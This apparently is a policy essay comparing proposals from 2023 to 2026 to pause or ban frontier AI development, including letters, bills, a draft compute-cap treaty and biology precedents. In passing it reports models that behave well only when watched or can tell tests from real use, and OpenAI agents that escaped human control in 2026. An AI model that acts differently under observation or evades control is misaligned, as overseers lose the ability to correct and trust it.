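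The comparison is weak, because researchers in a pause would still have the models that existed when it began. Belrose also underestimated how much they could learn from models of GPT-4's generation. Researchers later discovered, for example, that training such models on insecure code could make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. But she was right that some problems appear only in later models, and a pause would postpone learning about those. She also expected governments to require approval for safety experiments that might advance capabilities. Slow approvals could seriously delay the research that a pause was supposed to allow.

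Belrose was less afraid of misaligned AI than most supporters of a pause. Developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She argued that training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, since the plan would not help the model score well. A commenter answered that training does reward planning and gathering knowledge, which could lead a very capable system to seek power. Researchers also could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in the situations developers trained it on. Models have since become better at telling tests from real use, which supports the commenter's view. If ordinary training keeps models safe, a pause gives up progress for little benefit, but if it teaches them to behave well only when watched, researchers need more time.

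A pause could also damage public trust. If people halted AI and no disaster followed, they could not easily tell whether the halt had prevented one or the danger had never been real. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2019, when it withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions, and critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since. A pause would be far more expensive than a delayed release, so the public might be less willing to accept a second pause.

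There is little evidence so far that the public loses trust in warnings about AI when no catastrophe follows. No extinction followed the 2023 letter, yet calls to slow AI became more common and now have the support of many AI researchers. But nobody had lost money to a pause, and people may be less forgiving of a warning that has cost them money. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argues that campaigning for a pause is also a political mistake, even if its supporters are right about the risks. A government could reduce the danger to trust by stating in advance what researchers should learn during a pause and then publishing the results, which would give the public something to judge besides the absence of a catastrophe.

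### Permanence and concentrated power

Some moratoriums end much sooner than the ban on strep A vaccine trials did. In 1974 biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they ended the halt the following year after agreeing on safety rules. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. But an AI pause might last for decades if it required proof that superintelligence was safe, because nobody yet knows what such a proof would look like.

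Belrose feared that a pause would collapse if only some countries took part, and that it would last too long if all of them did. In a partial pause, progress elsewhere would put pressure on the participating countries to resume, possibly in a hurry. A global pause would remove that pressure, but she thought the global authority it required would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

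A long pause would become harder to enforce as AI methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The top estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Regulators would have to keep lowering the amount of compute that counts as dangerous and watch ever smaller groups of chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. One chip could do the same training in the same time after about ten years if efficiency triples annually, five years if it rises tenfold, and less than three if it rises sixtyfold. Progress would probably slow during a halt, but any that continued would require either more intrusive surveillance or restrictions on the research itself.

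A pause could also benefit the companies already in the lead. If a government froze frontier training but let companies sell existing models, the owners of the best ones would face no competition from newer models. Fudan University reports that analysts worry Anthropic's proposal would prolong the company's advantage in this way. Officials who decided which experiments counted as safety research would also gain power, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence them.

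However, a race could concentrate power even more than a pause would, because the company or government that first controlled a superintelligence might have no serious rivals. Belrose's fear of tyranny is therefore a reason to limit the powers of whoever enforces a pause. It counts against having a pause at all only if the enforcers would be more dangerous than the winner of a race. Inspecting large data centres requires much less power than governing the world, though inspecting every computer might require nearly as much.

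In the debate, a critic accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, arguing that a pause could be a stopgap while governments prepared stronger international regulation, which she had said she supported. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that anything will follow it, and that its supporters must ask whether a pause with nothing after it would be worse than no pause. This is a fair demand, but it applies to opponents of a pause too. They cannot compare the pause that governments would probably impose with an orderly, gradual development of AI that companies may not deliver.

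### Which pauses these arguments count against

Displacement is an argument against a pause that leaves capable rivals free to continue. The argument is strongest when one company stops alone and weaker when a country pauses for less time than its lead over rivals. It does not apply to a worldwide pause that every major developer obeys. Overhang can follow any pause during which chips or methods keep improving, but the danger is greatest if governments lift every restriction at once. They could reduce it by limiting the growth of chip stocks and by letting training runs grow only in steps, with tests after each step.

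Every pause on frontier training, including a worldwide one, would deprive researchers of newer models to study, though they may gain more from the extra time than they lose. Every pause also risks losing public trust, especially if it begins before most people can see the danger. A pause is more likely to become permanent if it has no clear conditions for ending, and more likely to concentrate power if it is worldwide, lasts a long time and gives officials wide discretion.

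Avoiding one of these problems can make another worse. A worldwide pause prevents AI development from moving to countries without one, but it needs stronger enforcement. A fixed end date helps keep a pause from becoming permanent, but developers may then resume before they know how to do so safely.

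## The moratorium proposals, from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to stop voluntarily for six months, while the most recent American bill would stop them by law and send some violators to prison for up to 20 years. In the years between, campaigners proposed measures ranging from a world treaty backed by airstrikes to a freeze on new data centres. Anyone proposing a halt has to decide what stops, what triggers the halt, how long it lasts, what would end it and who enforces it. Most of these proposals are vague on at least one of those points.

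### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

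The letter's signatories asked whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate even the fulfilling jobs, and to build minds that might one day outnumber and replace humans. They thought that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

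The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 asked for less than many people assumed. According to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause would not have covered AI research in general or systems already on the market, and it concerned only a "very small pool" of developers. The institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for a model's power, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so its competitors could not have known the exact threshold. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

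During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were supposed to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Six months was far too short for this, because nobody knew, or knows now, how to prove that a frontier model is safe to that standard. The letter didn't say whether training could resume if the protocols were unfinished. Its phrase "at least" allowed a longer pause, but nobody was responsible for deciding on one.

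Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public. The total eventually passed 30,000. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Goudarzi (2023) reported that two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, signed the statement on extinction two months later.

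PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the early list of names included fake signatures from Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, after which the institute began checking each new name. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Critics who thought Musk wanted his competitors to wait emphasized this donation, but it doesn't explain why thousands of other people signed.

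### The researchers who put present harms first

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the letter cited. The letter supported its claim that advanced AI could pose profound risks to society by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title refers to their view that such a model strings words together by probability, without understanding them.

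The four replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from the actions of people and companies. The harms they meant were worker exploitation, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted regulators to demand transparency, hold companies accountable and protect workers.

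They supported the letter's call for watermarks and other ways of telling real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the companies responsible and makes the companies' products sound better than they are. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, agreed with parts of the letter but complained that present dangers do not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

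The four were right that a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have helped anyone harmed by GPT-4 or a weaker system. Some of the letter's other requests would have helped, such as independent audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The objection is also more about priorities than the pause itself, since someone who cares mainly about exploited workers has no obvious reason to want larger models sooner. The claim that the danger was imaginary looks weaker now than the rest of the statement, because OpenAI's agents got out of human control in 2026. But the companies' accountability for what their systems do is still as weak as the four said.

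Other critics objected on practical grounds. Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling.

### What the laboratories did during the six months

No leading laboratory announced a pause, though OpenAI may have come close to observing one by accident. Altman said in April that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company would not start "for some time". OpenAI went on developing GPT-4 and the products built on it, which the letter allowed. A company between two large training runs can therefore comply with such a pause without changing its plans, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is holding back deliberately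 or has no run scheduled.

Google apparently did not comply. It merged its two main AI laboratories in April and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Training the largest version, announced in December, took about 5 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice as many as training GPT-4.

The letter's terms allowed much of what looked like defiance. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but neither model was more powerful than GPT-4. Musk announced xAI the same month, and a new company could buy chips and hire researchers throughout the six-month pause without breaking it. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Even if every laboratory had obeyed the pause, the money, chips and staff for larger models would have kept accumulating, as people who worry about overhang expect.

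Governments began to act, but none imposed a moratorium. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The letter probably helped put extreme risks on the agenda, but it is hard to say how much, because the popularity of ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute itself said that companies had spent the year investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger models.

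### Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay that March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He thought alignment might take decades to solve. Governments would shut down all the large chip clusters used to train AI. They would cap the compute anyone could use to train a model and lower the cap over the years as methods improved. They would also track every advanced chip sold. He was willing to consider an exemption for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on text from the internet.

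His passage on enforcement caused the most outrage. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war between nations. Some readers took this as a call for terrorism. He later explained that he meant force by states upholding an international agreement, but that is still a proposal to risk war. If his premise is right, the proposal follows fairly naturally, because a war that kills millions is better than an AI that kills everybody. But if the chance of extinction is 5%, as the median respondent to Grace's 2023 survey thought, a policy that makes nuclear war more likely needs a much more careful defence.

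In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design what the systems want, so a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival. They would forbid anyone to keep more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban the publication of research into more powerful and efficient methods of building AI. This ban goes beyond the 2023 essay and answers part of the overhang argument, since methods would be harder to improve during the halt. But it would also make it illegal to publish ordinary computer science papers. Colleagues at their institute have since drafted a treaty along these lines.

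### PauseAI

PauseAI turned the demand for a halt into a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma put his job as the head of a software firm on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, before the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended. It seeks a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, agreed by treaty and lasting until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

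An international agency would enforce the pause, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would allow training only if developers could guarantee safety, and release only if tests found no dangerous abilities. A guarantee is a very high standard, so the temporary pause might last as long as Yudkowsky's indefinite one. Meindertsma cites the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons as evidence that countries can make such agreements.

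PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, drew a handful of people. A year later, its members demonstrated in 13 countries before the AI summit in Seoul. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its promises on safety testing. PauseAI's campaign is small compared with the movements against nuclear weapons or climate change, and it is not known to have stopped any training run. But it has kept the demand for a pause alive when politicians and the press had lost interest.

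### The Statement on Superintelligence and the case for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month limit on training. The statement would instead limit what developers may build, until both conditions are met. A laboratory could therefore comply while training a model larger than any existing one, provided the model was not superintelligent.

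More than 800 people had signed by the day of publication, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 members of the public had added their names by the end of 2025. Support was broad partly because the statement specifies so little. The signatories did not have to agree on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or what would happen to a company that carried on.

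The first of these gaps is the most serious. Developers do not know in advance exactly what a training run will produce, so a ban on superintelligence has to stop them at some earlier point to work. Opponents say that nobody can define that point. Supporters can answer that legislators often ban things that are hard to define precisely, but somebody still has to choose a measurable threshold.

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the London campaign group ControlAI, wrote it with three co-authors. The plan would also ban some of the steps towards superintelligence, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to break out of their environment. National regulators would license large training runs under an international treaty. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules before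 a superintelligence exists.

By September 2026 the argument was about timing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot", which implies they had already had one. OpenAI's runaway agents moved politicians towards a halt within weeks, which suggests that warnings work, but legislators might not finish a law before a worse incident.

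That month the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence. Few such bills become law without the government's support. No country has yet enacted an explicit ban on superintelligence.

### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders's first bill, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States from the day it became law. Introduced on 25 March as S. 4214, it covers any site used to develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the liquid cooling or heavily powered racks typical of AI chips. The largest new data centres need about 50 times that much power. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is Sanders's partner in the House, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders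 and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

The moratorium has no time limit. It would end only if Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met three requirements. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products as safe before release. They would have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI and are protected from losing their jobs to it. They would also have to set conditions for new data centres, including that the centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, receive subsidies or go ahead without local consent.

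The secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites, and make future permits depend on compliance. The proposal contains no fines or prison terms. It would also forbid exporting computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. This partly answers the objection that AI development would move abroad, though China makes some of its own chips and already has others.

The bill is poorly targeted as a response to fears of catastrophe. Laboratories could keep training larger models in their existing data centres and improving their methods, so the bill would slow AI more than halt it. It would at least limit how many unused chips might accumulate. But most of the conditions for ending the moratorium concern jobs, household bills and the environment, so it could continue long after Congress had dealt with safety, or end with the central problem of alignment unsolved.

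The bill's findings quote AI executives in favour of slowing down. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would too, and Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Sanders uses these remarks to suggest that the industry agrees with him, but a halt in one country does not meet either man's condition.

The Senate referred S. 4214 to its commerce committee, and Congress has not passed it. Some states have considered their own versions. New York legislators, for example, proposed in February 2026 to stop issuing permits for new data centres for at least three years. Other countries have imposed halts, though for different reasons. Singapore effectively stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save electricity and land, then resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency rules. The Dutch government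 barred very large data centres for nine months in 2022 while it wrote planning rules. Both governments knew what they wanted to settle during the halt and could tell when they had settled it.

### Sanders's call for a pause

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Sanders shifted his focus from buildings to AI models. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to "stand by your words" and pause AI development. He quoted promises from each of their companies, including Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Sanders wrote that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold."

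This is the most effective form of the charge of inconsistency because it holds named companies to specific commitments. But the Anthropic promise Sanders quoted was from 2023, and the company had withdrawn it six months before he wrote. The OpenAI and Meta promises depend on thresholds that the companies define and test for themselves, and neither company had said it had crossed one. Sanders could reasonably answer that such promises are flawed because companies can withdraw them or decide for themselves when they apply.

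Sanders did not say how long the companies should stop or what would let them resume, and his Fox News article soon afterwards did not either, according to The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel's question about the purpose of the pause was fair at that stage.

The bill that followed, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), is more definite and combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

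Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that, so the threshold is lower than the 2023 letter's, and dozens of existing models exceed it. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

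Officials would use the pause to write rules, with no requirement that researchers make progress on alignment. Its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the rules could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted a race could shorten it by quickly staffing the department with people who would write weak rules.

The scope of the permanent ban is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people who use the word mean AI that is far more capable than humans. At the end of 2026, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the first definition covers models already on sale.

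The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already do this. By their own account, then, the bill would make it a crime to deliberately or recklessly develop, possess or fund the current frontier models. People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

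This criticism is sound, though Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes regulation in general. It may not trouble the sponsors much, because they want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and so evidently expect some existing systems to need changing. But a law that bans current models is a different proposal from a pause on larger ones, and legislators ought to know which they are voting for. The list of traits has one advantage over a compute threshold, because a developer could not escape the list by finding a way to train the same model with less compute.

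Some support for the bill came from inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed it. The engineer called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, had proposed a new regulator in July. By late September he thought that did not go far enough and backed a pause, according to Common Dreams.

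The bill still had little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans. The week it was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. He thought it might attract Republican votes. The new bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses once without defining.

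### The proposals compared

Companies' stopping rules take effect only when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Nearly all the proposals below would start immediately, or as soon as a law or treaty took effect. This timing suits people who distrust the tests, but it is the feature that Patel and others who want a later, better-timed pause like least.

| Proposal | What stops | What starts the halt | How long it lasts | What would end it | Who enforces it |
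|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories' agreement, at once | At least six months | The passing of time, ideally with safety protocols ready | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs and chip clusters | An international agreement | Indefinitely | No stated condition | States, by force if necessary |
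| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI | A treaty | No set length | Knowledge of how to build AI safely, and democratic control | An international agency |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and some steps towards it | National laws and a treaty | 20 years | The end of the term, with better institutions and science | National regulators and an international body |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | No set length | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
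| Data centre bill, 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres in the US | Enactment | No set length | New laws on safety, workers and communities | The energy secretary |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | US work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Enactment | No set length | A staffed department with clear rules | The new department and the courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Enactment | Permanently | Only a new law | The new department and the courts |

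The 2023 letter made the only proposal in the table that leading companies could have carried out themselves within weeks, and they chose not to. Later campaigners responded by making larger demands of governments, which have so far been no more willing to act than the companies were.

### What the public wants

In polls, majorities favor caution, and in some cases a ban. The three 2025 polls below covered different questions, so their percentages are not comparable.

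| Poll | Sample | The choice, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
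| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast development with little regulation |

Two of the three sponsors campaign against superintelligence, and their questions encourage cautious answers. Few people will say they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown it is safe, and the questions leave out delayed cures and the possibility of losing a lead to China. Gallup's question is better balanced because it gives a drawback for each option. But someone can prefer rules to speed without wanting a pause, so Amodei could have given the same answer as the majority.

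The polls also don't measure how much people care. A voter may favour a ban when asked and then choose a candidate because of housing or wages. People have more direct reasons to care about data centres, since they can see them and pay higher electricity bills near them. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by Cappelletti, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. The poll question wasn't about halting AI, and a person who opposes a local data centre may have no view on superintelligence. Still, such concerns help explain why Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, have both campaigned against data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported.

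## Whether a halt could be enforced

People who want to halt AI development often cite biology, where scientists have stopped or ruled out some research because it seemed too dangerous. These halts needed little enforcement, because few people could do the work and companies made little money from it.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no violation came to light. Few laboratories could do the work, and their staff tended to know each other.

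The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier work they would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The NIH relaxed these rules over the following years as the experiments caused no harm.

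When biologists paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974, almost no industry existed to object. Genentech, the first company to commercialize the technology, began in 1976. The next year it emerged that a university team in San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. So competition strained the rules almost as soon as there was something to win. An AI halt would have to bind companies that have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars. The biologists could also write safety rules within months because they knew roughly how to contain a microbe, but nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

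### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after several accidents in US government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The pause applied to experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or more contagious through the air. Researchers could still test natural strains, and officials could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to resume. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

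Only the US government had to agree to this pause, and it knew who was affected because it funded the work. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. Few companies had much to lose, and the opposition came mostly from virologists, who thought the pause would slow work on vaccines and pandemic preparation. Withholding grants would not stop a frontier AI developer, which gets its money from investors and customers. During the pause, officials also had to judge what an experiment would produce before anyone had done it, and AI regulators would face the same problem.

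### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards making a mirror bacterium themselves, asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it.

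This is the closest parallel to a prohibition on superintelligence, because the scientists wanted to stop before anyone had made mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least ten years away. A project to build one would need specialists and unusual materials for years, so for now it would be hard to keep secret. The scientists did not object to mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, so companies could give up mirror bacteria and keep the most likely source of profits. But almost every step towards superintelligence produces something that people will pay for.

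In one respect, a halt would be easier to enforce in AI than in biology. A biologist can do dangerous work at an ordinary laboratory bench, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Most plans for an international halt therefore start with the chips.

### The draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons for an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, left open who would enforce a prohibition. A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft since the 2023 one. Under this agreement, the United States and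 China would enforce the prohibition together, through an executive council that acts only by consensus and can admit other countries later. A technical body would set the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

The rules for training depend on compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
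| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and 50 to 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft describes limits on what a model can do as preferable to limits on compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

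*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to prohibit training above a stated amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *A Narrow Path* and one other proposal set the highest limit, which is a thousand times the lowest. The limits vary this widely because no one knows much about how much compute makes training dangerous.

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could limit how many the world makes each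 year. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

The draft agreement would also ban or monitor research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

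A country that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get into the site within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no such veto, although no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. If the United States or China blocked an inspection, the other would at least have reason to suspect cheating, and both would also gather their own intelligence.

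Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them began working towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate for such attacks, but the country under attack would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The draft accepts this risk on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

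The agreement would have no end date. The authors suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and an internationally monitored project could proceed cautiously. They expect this could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. The authors acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

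### A worked example

Suppose a university has 64 H100s in one building. The cluster is four times the limit, so the university must register it and keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. It cannot avoid this by putting 16 chips in each of four buildings, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rules.

Whether the university may train a given model depends on the compute required. A common estimate is

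operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. A model with 7 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations. The table shows how the draft would classify this run and some others. The times assume, as the draft does, that the chips use a fast, low-precision format and reach half their maximum speed.

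| What the university wants to train | Operations | Time on 64 H100s | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 5 hours | Allowed without approval |
| New model, 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 8 days | Needs approval |
| Existing model, 70 billion parameters, 500 billion more tokens | 2.1 × 10^23 | 38 days | Prohibited |
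| New model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3 years | Prohibited |

If the university used 2.1 × 10^23 operations to train a new model instead of an existing one, it would need approval but would not break the ban. The limit for existing models is lower because they may already be near the frontier, and a little more training could take them past it.

### What inspectors could see

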